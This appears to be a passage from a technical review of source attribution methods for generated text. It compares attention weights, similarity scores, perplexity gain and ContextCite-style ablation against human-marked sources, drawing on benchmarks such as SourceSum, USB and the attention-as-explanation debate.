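Juraska and Walker interpret their results as evidence about what the model knows. They write that encoder-decoder models are "aware of the semantic constraints" but that standard decoding doesn't fully use this knowledge. In the Xbox example, they take the attention at the end of the question to suggest that the model "is aware" that it omitted the platform.

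A simpler explanation for that attention is that higher layers tend to attend to whatever could come next, and the platform was the only field the model could still have added. A high weight on "Xbox" might therefore mark a possible continuation. It would then be a good warning sign of an omission even if nothing in the model represented it as one.

The experiments only partly support the stronger reading. With BART-base, adding the omission test to the other two reduced the error rate from 1.39% to 1.09%. With T5-small, the model in the Xbox example, it had a negligible effect. The signal could still be present in T5-small, since the test can only delete false records and there may have been few to delete. But the overall drop in T5-small's errors isn't evidence that the model detects its omissions.

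Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, found signs of omissions at an earlier stage, in the encoder's output. They trained BART to describe small sets of facts, such as where a person was born and lives, and annotators marked the people, places and other items that its texts left out. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from the encoder's output whether the text would mention a given item. Its balanced accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and fell to 0.49 when they gave the encoder random weights.

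The encoder finishes before the decoder writes the first word, so the classifier can't be detecting a trace of a past omission. Faille and colleagues conclude that the encoder gives a weaker signal for items that the text later omits. They also generated texts with four decoding methods and found considerable overlap in the omitted items. This suggests that decoding is not the main cause of omissions, although SEA-GUIDE's results show that the candidates often include a more complete sentence.

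Faille and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations and that researchers would need to change the encoder's output to test for a cause. Juraska and Walker did not run a similar test on the Xbox example, which would have meant blocking attention to the platform at the last step and measuring whether the model became more or less likely to end the sentence.

### From choosing a sentence to showing a source

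SEA-GUIDE's lower error rates show that a few carefully selected weights carry usable information about which fields a sentence mentions. They don't show that those weights explain why the model produced particular words. Juraska and Walker selected layers and thresholds that reduced errors and kept the text close to the references, and they never removed a field to see which words changed.

In the verbatim test, the high weight on "third" appears after the model has already written "third", so it can't have caused that choice. It is still a useful record of what the model copied, which is enough for SEA-GUIDE. The weight on "poor" just before "distasteful" is more likely to be a cause, but confirming that would require changing the rating or blocking the attention.

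SEA-GUIDE uses the weights to choose a sentence and never shows them to a user. Turning them into source highlights would take another step, because a highlight has to connect a field to particular words, while choosing a sentence requires only a list of the fields it mentions. A display based on the verbatim test would have to move each link back by one token, or it would link the Xbox field to "and" in a phrase such as "for Xbox and PC".

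The paraphrase test could cause worse errors. It might link the Xbox field to a word about multiplayer games because "Xbox" had high attention when the model wrote that word. If the sentence also mentioned the Xbox elsewhere, the mistake would not affect SEA-GUIDE's choice, but a reader would see a false source. The slot error rate doesn't measure whether words are linked to the right fields, so a highlighting tool would need its own evaluation.

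### Newer links between text and table cells

Recent work has moved from short lists of fields to whole tables, often using the self-attention of decoder-only models. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that attention in the middle layers concentrates on cells relevant to the question. For 200 questions that required looking up a value, they took the 20 cells with the most attention in layers 10 to 15. These cells corresponded to the model's answer in 53.0% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and 43.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, a low rate for such a long list.

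Wang and colleagues also tested whether the models needed attention to the table. They blocked it in one quarter of the layers at a time, and blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. This is causal evidence that the table mattered, but because they blocked the whole table at once, it can't show which cell a particular word came from.

In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added up the attention on each cell's tokens and compared the totals with cells that people had confirmed as relevant. For Qwen3-8B, the AUC was 0.62 (guessing gives 0.5). LLaDA-8B, which can attend to tokens on both sides of a position, reached 0.68. Shuffling the rows changed the scores, more for Qwen than for LLaDA. A highlight based on these weights could therefore change with the order of the rows even when the facts stayed the same.

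Like SEA-GUIDE, Kwok and colleagues' system uses attention to guide a model. One component plans which table cells each reasoning step should use, and another measures how much of the attention to the table falls on those cells. Kwok and colleagues describe attention as a proxy for whether a step uses the intended evidence, not a complete causal explanation.

Other systems search for supporting cells after the text is generated. *TraceBack*, by Anvekar, Park and colleagues (2026), prompts a language model to select columns, filter rows, break the question into smaller ones, and match each part of the answer to cells. This can find evidence whose values don't appear in the answer. If an answer says an event lasted 50 seconds, the supporting cells are its start and end times, neither of which needs to contain "50".

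Anvekar and colleagues compared this with a method that combines gradient and attention scores for each cell. Precision is the share of marked cells that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' cells that the method found:

| Dataset | TraceBack precision | TraceBack recall | Gradient and attention precision | Gradient and attention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 74% | 67% | 43% | 54% |
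| FetaQA (Wikipedia tables) | 90% | 79% | 57% | 44% |
| AITQA (airline reports) | 52% | 95% | 19% | 97% |

On the airline reports, the gradient and attention scores found almost every correct cell, but only by also marking many wrong ones. The comparison with TraceBack isn't entirely fair to these scores, because TraceBack used GPT-4o and the method based on them used Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also measures only whether the cells support an answer, because the annotators marked the cells that justify it.

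*TableTale* (2026) applies a similar approach to scientific papers. Its three software agents link phrases in the text to a cell, row, column or larger region of a table. Linking to more than single cells is useful because a phrase such as "the best results overall" may depend on a whole column.

Asking a model to name its evidence works less well, at least for small models. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave four models of about 4 billion parameters a question, its correct answer and a table, and asked them to name the supporting cells. Average accuracy was 34% when the table was an image, 26% when it was Markdown text, and under 1% when it was JSON, a common data format. The same models answered about half of the questions correctly in each format. With Markdown tables, they identified the right row 72% of the time and the right column 30% of the time.

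A system can avoid this search by linking values to their fields as it writes. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen et al., 2023) presents SymGen, a method in which the model writes a field's name where its value should go, and ordinary software inserts the value. For example, the model might write "The council backed a [cost] bridge", and the software would fill in "$40 million". The link doesn't depend on attention or text similarity.

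In a test on 20 basketball games, more than 99% of these references pointed to the right field. Searching the data for matching values was right only 35% to 46% of the time, because the same number can appear in many places in a game's statistics. SymGen's references also show a limited kind of influence, since changing the cost field would change the price in the finished sentence. They don't show why the model mentioned the price or whether the surrounding words are true. The link in "The council rejected a [cost] bridge" would be just as accurate even if the council had approved the bridge, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a correct reference may be false.

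*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) extends the idea from inserting values to running queries. A language model helps write queries over the data, and a programming language called Fluid tracks the data used to produce each result, so readers can trace a claim in the text back to that data.

Even a cell that exactly matches a value in the text may not support the statement. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions about company filings. They checked separately whether each number matched its cited source and whether it referred to the right company, concept, period and unit. In 68% to 82% of the claims that failed at least one check, the number was copied or calculated correctly but had the wrong meaning.

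GPT-6 Astra answered that the Point72 investment group held 256 shares of the game company Take-Two Interactive. The number was in the filing, but it was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares. On questions about such groups, about 91% of the numbers matched their sources, but fewer than half referred to what the answer claimed. A highlight on the cell containing "256" would make the answer look well supported unless it also showed the firm's name.

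## How well each signal finds the sentences people mark as sources

Similarity scores, attention weights and ablation can all rank the sentences of an article, so one set of human judgments can test all three. Suhara and Alikaniotis built the SourceSum benchmark for this purpose. They had expert annotators mark which sentences in a news article contributed to a summary sentence, then measured how high each method ranked those sentences.

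### Building the benchmark

The annotators annotated 2,000 pairs of articles and summaries from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. PEGASUS generated some of the summaries, and the rest were the datasets' own reference summaries. XSum is more abstractive. About 24% of the words in PEGASUS's XSum summaries do not occur in the article, compared with 3% for CNN/DailyMail.

The annotators decided whether each article sentence "would be valuable in writing the summary" or whether someone could write the summary without it. In an earlier pilot study, they chose between "essential", "related" and "unrelated", and often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. It reached 0.8 after the researchers reduced the labels to two, clarified the definitions and dropped articles of more than 15 sentences.

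The annotators also judged whether the marked sentences alone were enough to write the summary. On CNN/DailyMail, they were enough for 95% of PEGASUS's summaries and 88% of the reference summaries, but on XSum for only 37% and 30%. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary, and the rest of the article may not repeat its facts.

Suhara and Alikaniotis kept the 1,211 pairs that passed, of which only 238 come from XSum. This filter guarantees that every article contains evidence to find, but it also removes the invented statements that readers most need a warning about. SourceSum therefore can't show whether a method would leave an article unmarked when nothing in it supports the summary.

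### Scoring a ranking

To avoid choosing a threshold for each method, Suhara and Alikaniotis scored the whole ranking with two measures from research on search engines.

The first is mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of the average precision over all pairs. SourceSum counts a sentence as a source if two annotators marked it. Suppose the sources of "The council backed a $40 million bridge" are S1 (approval) and S4 (price). ROUGE-1 ranked S1 first, S5 second and S4 third. Precision is 1 at S1, because the top sentence is a source, and 2/3 at S4, because two of the top three are. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83. The average of the three ROUGE scores ranks S4 second, so the average precision for that ranking is 1.

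The second measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), uses the number of votes each sentence received. In its common form, it adds up

vᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

over the ranking, where vᵢ is the number of votes for the sentence in position i, and divides the total by the best total that any order could achieve. If S1 had three votes, S4 two and S5 one, the ROUGE-1 ranking would score 4.63 out of a possible 4.76, or 0.97. The same mistake costs less here than under MAP, partly because S5 has a vote of its own.

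### Perplexity gain

The ablation score in this comparison is perplexity gain, described earlier as the rise in the model's perplexity on a summary after someone deletes a sentence from the article. For a summary Y of T tokens and an article X, perplexity is

PPL(Y | X) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, X)).

Suppose the bridge summary has seven tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, which makes the perplexity 2. Deleting S4 might lower the probability of "$40" to 0.01 and leave the others unchanged. Perplexity would then rise to about 3.5, giving S4 a gain of 1.5. If deleting S2 changed nothing, its gain would be 0. A sentence can therefore rank high because it supplies one fact, even if the summary shares little of its wording.

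### The three signals side by side

The table gives MAP for each method. SimCSE compares sentence embeddings. LexRank ranks sentences by how central they are to the article and does not use the summary, so it serves as a baseline.

| Method | XSum, PEGASUS | XSum, reference | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS | CNN/DailyMail, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gain | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.814 | 0.747 |
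| SimCSE | 0.702 | 0.709 | 0.847 | 0.817 |
| BERTScore | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.854 | 0.793 |
| ROUGE | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.848 | 0.809 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| LexRank | 0.530 | 0.544 | 0.423 | 0.454 |
| Cross-attention | 0.476 | – | 0.354 | – |

Perplexity gain did best on XSum, and the similarity scores did best on CNN/DailyMail. This would make sense if similarity works better when a summary copies its source than when it rewords it. The lead on XSum is less certain than it appears in the table, since each XSum column is based on only 119 pairs. Perplexity gain may have done worse on CNN/DailyMail because news articles repeat their main facts. If two sentences report the same decision, deleting either one leaves the other, so neither gets a large gain.

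Perplexity gain computed with PEGASUS found the marked sentences for reference summaries, which PEGASUS did not write, almost as well as it found those for PEGASUS's own summaries. A model trained on XSum therefore seems able to identify which sentences make a summary likely, whoever wrote it. The score may work here as much by detecting sentences that support the summary as by detecting those that influenced its writing. These results suggest a weaker conclusion than Suhara and Alikaniotis's claim that identifying the sources of an abstractive summary requires access to the model that wrote it.

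The GPT-3.5 result is of little use for judging current models. The prompt contained the summary, only one sentence from the article, and a request for a score from 0 to 100.

### What the annotators marked

One of the paper's examples is an XSum summary reporting that the Nigg Energy Park, in the Scottish county of Ross-shire, had won a contract to assemble turbines for offshore wind farms. Annotators marked the article's first sentence, which reports that the site's owner had secured work on a wind farm, and its eighth, which quotes a minister on what the contract would do for the energy park. Perplexity gain ranked these two sentences highest. ROUGE and BERTScore both chose a sentence about the benefits of "this contract" to Ross-shire and another about towing the assembled turbines out to sea. Cross-attention gave its highest rank to the article's last sentence, a general remark about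 other Scottish wind farms.

Neither of the marked sentences mentions assembling turbines. The article's second sentence says that Siemens will use the yard to assemble them, but the annotators left it unmarked. A tool that highlighted this sentence would lose points even though it is good evidence for part of the summary.

The labels also don't show which sentences PEGASUS used. The annotators had no access to the model's computation and judged which sentences would help somebody write the summary. To test whether the marked sentences were enough for the model, Suhara and Alikaniotis deleted all the others and generated new summaries. On XSum, ROUGE-1 against the references fell from 53.4 to 48.4 for PEGASUS and from 50.3 to 47.3 for BART. On CNN/DailyMail, it rose slightly for both models.

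Given the full text of a story about a local election, PEGASUS wrote that the Conservatives had taken control of Derbyshire County Council. When it had only the marked sentences, it attributed a quotation to "Conservative leader Simon Danczuk". Danczuk's name is not in the article, which gives the leader's name as Barry Lewis.

The unmarked sentences in XSum articles therefore affected what the models wrote, probably by providing context. But removing about two-thirds of an article also leaves a disjointed text unlike those the models saw in training, which may explain some of the drop. The experiment removed all the unmarked sentences at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

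### Why cross-attention did so badly

Cross-attention scored below LexRank on both datasets and hardly better than chance. It scored 0.476 on XSum and 0.354 on CNN/DailyMail. XSum articles average close to ten sentences, three of them marked, and ranking that many sentences at random gives an expected average precision of about 0.45. For CNN/DailyMail, the averages are close to twelve sentences and two marked, which gives about 0.33.

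The score was an average of the attention weights over all heads, layers, summary words and words in the source sentence. As the earlier example with four heads showed, such an average can hide a single head that copies a figure. The result is good evidence against this average, but it does not rule out more selective uses of the weights, such as SEA-GUIDE's choice of layers and thresholds.

Averaging attention over heads and layers can work, however. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of average in two decoder-only models that summarized radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations, but changed the later steps. Each output token counted as one vote for the source sentence with the highest total attention from that token, and the method cited every source sentence that received a large enough share of the votes. This prevents a token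 with extreme weights from outweighing the rest, as it can in SourceSum's average.

This method reached an F1 of 88% to 97% against reference citations, but those citations came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked only 100 output sentences by hand. Embedding similarity and the models' own citations scored only 29% to 42%, compared with 27% to 31% for random choice. Embeddings did far better than chance in SourceSum, so the versions in this comparison may have been weak.

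Yan and colleagues also tested whether low, spread-out attention could warn of unsupported sentences, which SourceSum leaves out. Attention had an AUC of 0.77 for a model trained on medical data and 0.59 for a general one, compared with 0.76 and 0.70 for embedding similarity. They describe their attention scores as correlational and make no causal claim for them.

### Matching facts instead of sentences

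Marking whole sentences is imprecise. S4 supports the price of the bridge, but half of it is about the start date. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) therefore matches propositions. A proposition is a single fact made up of a predicate and its arguments, such as "the work will cost $40 million".

Crowdworkers matched propositions in human-written summaries to propositions in sets of news articles, and one researcher reviewed every match. The team then compared three automatic methods, counting a match as correct if its spans overlapped the human ones enough in both texts.

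| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, two best matches | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| ROUGE, BERTScore and entailment combined | 35% | 37% | 36% |
| SuperPAL | 66% | 44% | 52% |

SuperPAL is a classifier that Ernst and colleagues trained on about 23,000 matching pairs of propositions and 220,000 non-matching ones. They chose some of the non-matching pairs for their high BERTScores. One such pair scored above 0.89, although the summary describes 500 anti-government activists surrendering and the article describes 15 anti-government armed groups making peace with the government.

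The comparison disadvantages ROUGE because it must always return two matches, which lowers its precision when there is only one to find. But the comparison also helps ROUGE, because the researchers discarded pairs with low ROUGE, BERTScore and entailment scores before the crowdworkers saw them. The test therefore contains few matches that all these scores would miss.

ROUGE again did worse on more abstractive summaries. Its F1 was 42% on Multi-News, whose summaries stay closer to the articles, and 26% on the DUC collections. SuperPAL's F1 fell less, from 56% to 48%. It could connect a summary's mention of "civil lawsuits against hate groups" to an article's "major legal fights against the Ku Klux Klan", even though the two phrases share few words.

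An entailment check can also improve embedding matches. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) used embeddings to group equivalent claims from different articles and tested the groups against human alignments. When each claim had to entail the other, 90% of the grouped pairs belonged together, compared with 71% without that check. Guan's example is "30 killed" and "47 killed", which have similar embeddings despite the different death tolls.

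*Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization* (2023) tested how well several scores predicted people's judgments of whether a review supported a summary sentence. SummaC, which is based on entailment, was more accurate than SuperPAL, which was more accurate than ROUGE. But checking entailment against one source sentence at a time worked poorly when the information was split between sentences, as the decision and the price are in the bridge article.

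### What human labels add

Similarity scores are often used to create training data for systems that find evidence. Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *USB*, tested how much this costs. They took the opening sections of 1,988 Wikipedia articles as summaries and had annotators mark the sentences in the rest of each article that supported them. They then trained the same model, Flan-T5 Large, on labels from different sources and compared its choices with the human ones:

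| Source of training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Sentence with the highest ROUGE-L | 40.9% |
| Shared names and other entities | 47.0% |
| SuperPAL | 53.8% |
| People, 5% of the training set | 70.9% |
| People, full training set (765 articles) | 77.7% |

Training on human labels for about 38 articles worked better than training on ROUGE labels for all 765. The ROUGE labels did worse partly because the rule behind them picks only one source sentence, while people marked four or more for 27% of the summary sentences. The model also learns from human labels how much evidence these annotators expected, which no similarity score can measure. The annotators' interface highlighted entities that the summary sentence shared with the article, so their choices may favor sentences with matching names.

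These labels concern support alone. Wikipedia's editors wrote the opening sections, and no summarization model was involved.

### Current language models

Early attempts to prompt language models for evidence scored poorly. GPT-3.5 scored 26.8% on the USB task after seeing four examples. In *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments*, Ernst, Shapira and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to find the passages that matched a summary proposition in a set of about three articles. It reached a word-level F1 of 0.22 without an example and 0.32 with one, while SuperPAL reached 0.36. Five annotators marked the same sample, and the average overlap between two annotators' passages was 0.72.

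Later models do much better, although the tasks differ too much to compare scores directly. In *TracSum*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to summarize one aspect of a medical abstract, such as the participants or side effects, and cite the sentences they had used. A citation counted only if it was in the reference set and an entailment model classified it as supporting the summary. F1 was 70% for GPT-4o and 72% for Llama-3.1-70B. A much smaller Llama model reached 77% after being trained to select relevant sentences before summarizing them.

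Chu and colleagues built a variant that selected sentences first but also let the summarizer read the full abstract, and it scored 75%. The score fell to 64% when the system wrote the summary first and then searched for its sources. Accuracy also varied by topic, from 93% for treatment duration, which most of the abstracts do not mention, to 50% for outcomes, which often involve many sentences.

The most recent of these tests again used summaries written by people. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) divided 32 texts, from news stories to podcasts and court transcripts, into clauses and used models to identify which clauses contributed to each of five summaries. With one worked example in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 reached an F1 of 0.60, GPT-5.6 Terra 0.56 and the smaller Qwen 3.8 27B 0.50. The F1 between two human annotators was 0.70. The researchers switched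 off the models' reasoning to save money, so current models can probably do better.

The best automatic result, 0.62, came from a classifier that combined the answers of Claude and GPT with linguistic features, including ROUGE and embedding similarity. It also used grammatical and other annotations made by hand, so it would not work on a new text without similar annotations.

Some of the remaining errors resemble those of similarity scores. One summary described money as a form of debt whose value depends on the amount in circulation. GPT matched this to "You can borrow from your own people", which is on the same subject but is not the source. Another summary, of a conversation about a board game, mentioned cards. Claude chose "So you can't have a set", which refers to the cards only indirectly, instead of "How many cards do you have?"

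## Whether attention weights predict the effect of removing input

Annotators can judge which sentences support a summary, but finding out which ones influenced it takes an experiment. Researchers can change a model's attention weights or remove part of its input, then check whether the output changes. These two methods can give different results for the same text. Early experiments mostly changed the attention weights of classifiers, which sort text into categories instead of writing it. Later experiments remove input from language models and use the results to learn which attention weights to trust.

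### Changing the weights in classifiers

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested networks with one attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, an older encoder that reads a text word by word in both directions. The tasks included rating film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news stories. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

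Attention weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance. A gradient shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in a word, and a leave-one-out score shows how much deleting the word changes the output. On IMDb film reviews, the average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.37 between attention weights and gradients and about 0.30 between attention weights and leave-one-out scores. A tau of 0.37 means that two rankings put about two out of three pairs of words in the same order. Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed much better with each other.

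The BiLSTM seems to cause much of the problem. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with an encoder that processes each word separately, tau between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. A BiLSTM, like a transformer encoder, mixes context into each position, so the weight on one position can reflect words elsewhere.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the words and changed the attention weights. The model had given a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01, meaning strongly negative, with a high weight on "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and still gave 0.01. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction would be misleading.

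However, this experiment doesn't show whether the word "waste" mattered. Suppose the encoder has spread the meaning of "waste" across the review, so that the vector at "waste" contributes a score of −5.0 and the vector at "was" contributes −4.8. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a total of −4.98, and swapping the weights gives −4.82. The probability that the review is positive is 0.007 in the first case and 0.008 in the second. Swapping the weights barely changes the prediction, but deleting "waste" from the review could change it a great deal, because both vectors would lose the word's meaning.

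Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their effect on the output, regardless of which words those vectors represent. In classifiers with five or ten categories, they set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted category. This is surprising because the attention layer in these models combined one vector per sentence, and texts typically had ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that a text often contains several sentences that are each enough to identify its category.

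They then removed vectors one after another until the category changed. If the weights were a good guide to importance, removing the highest-weighted vectors first should have changed it quickly. But for every model with an encoder that mixed context, ranking the vectors by gradient changed the category faster in at least 1.6 times as many texts as ranking them by attention did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

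### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. A trained model calculates its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace replaced those weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and a two-category classifier reduces their weighted vectors to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

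Jain and Wallace had already acknowledged part of this, writing that the attention layer might assign a low probability to the alternative weights and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether these classifiers needed attention at all, by giving every word the same weight. On a news-sorting task, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they excluded that dataset from further discussion, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained the model with learned attention from eight random starting points to see how much the weights varied between runs. For patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely, which makes it less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different ones.

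To check whether the weights contain useful information, they gave them to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They compared the original model's weights with equal weights, with weights the simple network learned for itself, and with adversarial weights. The adversarial weights came from a model that they had trained to make the same predictions as the original while attending to different words. The table shows the simple network's F1:

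| Weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film-review sentences) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, while the adversarial ones were much worse on three. This is good evidence that trained weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they show how much each word influenced the original model's prediction. A word can help the simple network predict the category even if the original model would have made the same prediction without it. The weights may also contain information the original model had already extracted from the context. For example, the model may give negative words more weight once it has recognized a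 negative review.

The two sides were therefore partly defending different claims. Trained attention weights can carry information about which words matter for a task and still poorly predict the effect of removing a word. These experiments also used small networks that produced one answer per text. Jain and Wallace left text generation for future work, and Serrano and Smith warned that their test would not directly apply to it, since almost any change to the input might change the next word.

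### Poor alignments in translation

Ferrando and Costa-jussà extended the debate to cross-attention in 2021. In many of their model's alignment errors, the weights linked an English word to the end of the German sentence. They argue that these errors reflect how the model produced the word.

To test this, they added a small amount of random noise to the embeddings of the German sentence and measured how much the probability of the next English word varied. They then did the same with the English words already written. In the phrase "I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report", the word "by" depended mainly on the preceding English, especially "begin". When predicting "by", the model gave high attention to the tokens at the end of the German sentence. Attending to those tokens can be a way of skipping the source, so the weights aligned "by" poorly with the German but were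 a fairly accurate sign that the model was relying on its own earlier words.

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". The weights, combined with the lengths of the value vectors, can indicate how much the decoder takes from the source at each step. They weren't tested on individual words, because the experiment added noise to the entire source sentence, so it doesn't show which German word the prediction depends on.

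### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

ContextCite, the method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues for text in a prompt, measures influence by removing many random combinations of sentences instead of one sentence at a time. For a text of d sentences, it works as follows:

1. Draw a list v of d zeros and ones, with equal chances of each, and delete every sentence that has a zero.
2. Give the model the remaining text and calculate f(v), the probability that it produces the original statement after the part of the response that came before it.
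3. Repeat this with at least 32 random lists, and convert each probability to the logit scale: g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))).
4. Fit the linear model g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. The weight wᵢ is the influence score of sentence i.

Logits have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a linear model better than probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the number of runs low, since in theory the number needed grows in proportion to k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total number of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

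A weight of w means that including the sentence multiplies the estimated odds of the model generating the statement by eʷ. In another example, Llama-3-8B wrote that the musician Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence giving the album's release date had a weight of 1.79, which multiplies the odds by about six. The sentence listing King Crimson among the artists he had worked with had a weight of 1.46, or a factor of about four. ContextCite identified both sentences, although each supports only part of the statement.

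Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate influence scores in two ways. The top-k log-probability drop is

log p(statement | full text) − log p(statement | text without the k highest-scoring sentences).

A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for random removals. It is the rank correlation, across removals, between the total score of the remaining sentences and the actual probability. An LDS of 1 means the totals put every removal in the right order.

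The ContextCite paper tested its method on news summaries and two question-answering datasets, using up to 1,000 examples from each. It compared ContextCite with leave-one-out scores, gradients, sentence-embedding similarity, and attention weights averaged over all heads and layers. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat all four. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so its success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another.

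The comparison favors ContextCite in one respect, because it learns from random removals and is then tested on removals. This is fair if influence means the effect of deleting sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues define it, but deletion has its own problems.

### What deletion can miss or distort

Like perplexity gain, leave-one-out scores can miss a fact that the text states twice. Suppose the bridge article also contained "The $40 million bridge will have four lanes" (S6). These are invented probabilities that the model writes "$40" after "The council backed a":

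| Sentences in the article | Probability of "$40" | Logit | Probability from the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 and S6 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.99 |
| S4 only | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.76 |
| S6 only | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 | 0.09 |

Deleting either sentence alone lowers the log-probability by just 0.01, so leave-one-out scores make both look unimportant, but deleting both lowers it by 3.86. Random removals include cases where both are missing, and a linear fit to the four rows (without the LASSO penalty) gives each sentence a large weight of 3.4.

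The fit still describes the model badly. It predicts that deleting S4 alone would reduce the probability to 0.76, but the probability stays at 0.94. The LDS would nevertheless be a perfect 1, because it depends only on the order of the four cases, which the fit gets right.

Random removals also fail when more sentences repeat the same information. If ten sentences stated the price, only one in 1,024 random removals would drop all ten on average, so 32 removals would almost certainly miss the effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model may fail when many sentences contain the same information, and they suggest holding back some removals to check the fit.

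Deletion can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. If the model then becomes more likely to write that John visits San Francisco, the removal has created new evidence for that statement. In the bridge article, deleting S1 leaves "The vote was seven to two" with no indication of what the vote was about. Replacing a sentence with a placeholder would show that something is missing, but the placeholder would also be unusual input for most models.

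A third problem is that a model can draw on its earlier output instead of directly on the source. Suppose it writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old" about someone whose birth year is in the source. ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can calculate it from the previous sentence. A highlighting tool would then leave the age unmarked even though it depends indirectly on the source.

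Another limitation is that ContextCite, with 32 removals, takes about 32 times as much computation as the original response, although the runs can happen in parallel and the same runs serve every statement in the response. Deleting each sentence once would take about as much computation for the news articles in the test, which averaged 32 sentences. ContextCite saves more computation on long texts, such as the Wikipedia articles in one of the datasets, which averaged 166 sentences.

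ContextCite can also help check whether the source text supports an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked it whether they justified the answer. The model distinguished correct from incorrect answers better this way than when it reread the whole text.

### Cross-attention in speech models

ContextCite's attention test used decoder-only models, which have no cross-attention. Papi and colleagues tested cross-attention in encoder-decoder models that transcribe or translate speech from a spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy at each time and frequency. To build a saliency map for each output token, they masked random parts of the spectrogram 20,000 times and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted. They also made maps of the encoder's output by masking its vectors. They compared both kinds of map with attention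 weights averaged over heads and layers, in three models of 125 million to 878 million parameters.

The correlation (Pearson's r) between attention weights and input saliency was mostly between 0.5 and 0.6. For saliency computed on the encoder's output, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. Attention should match encoder-output saliency better, because cross-attention uses the encoder's vectors after context mixing. In the smallest model, the correlation rose from 0.58 for the input to 0.75 for the encoder's output. Context mixing therefore explains some of the mismatch, but the weights only partly predict saliency even for the vectors that the decoder attends to.

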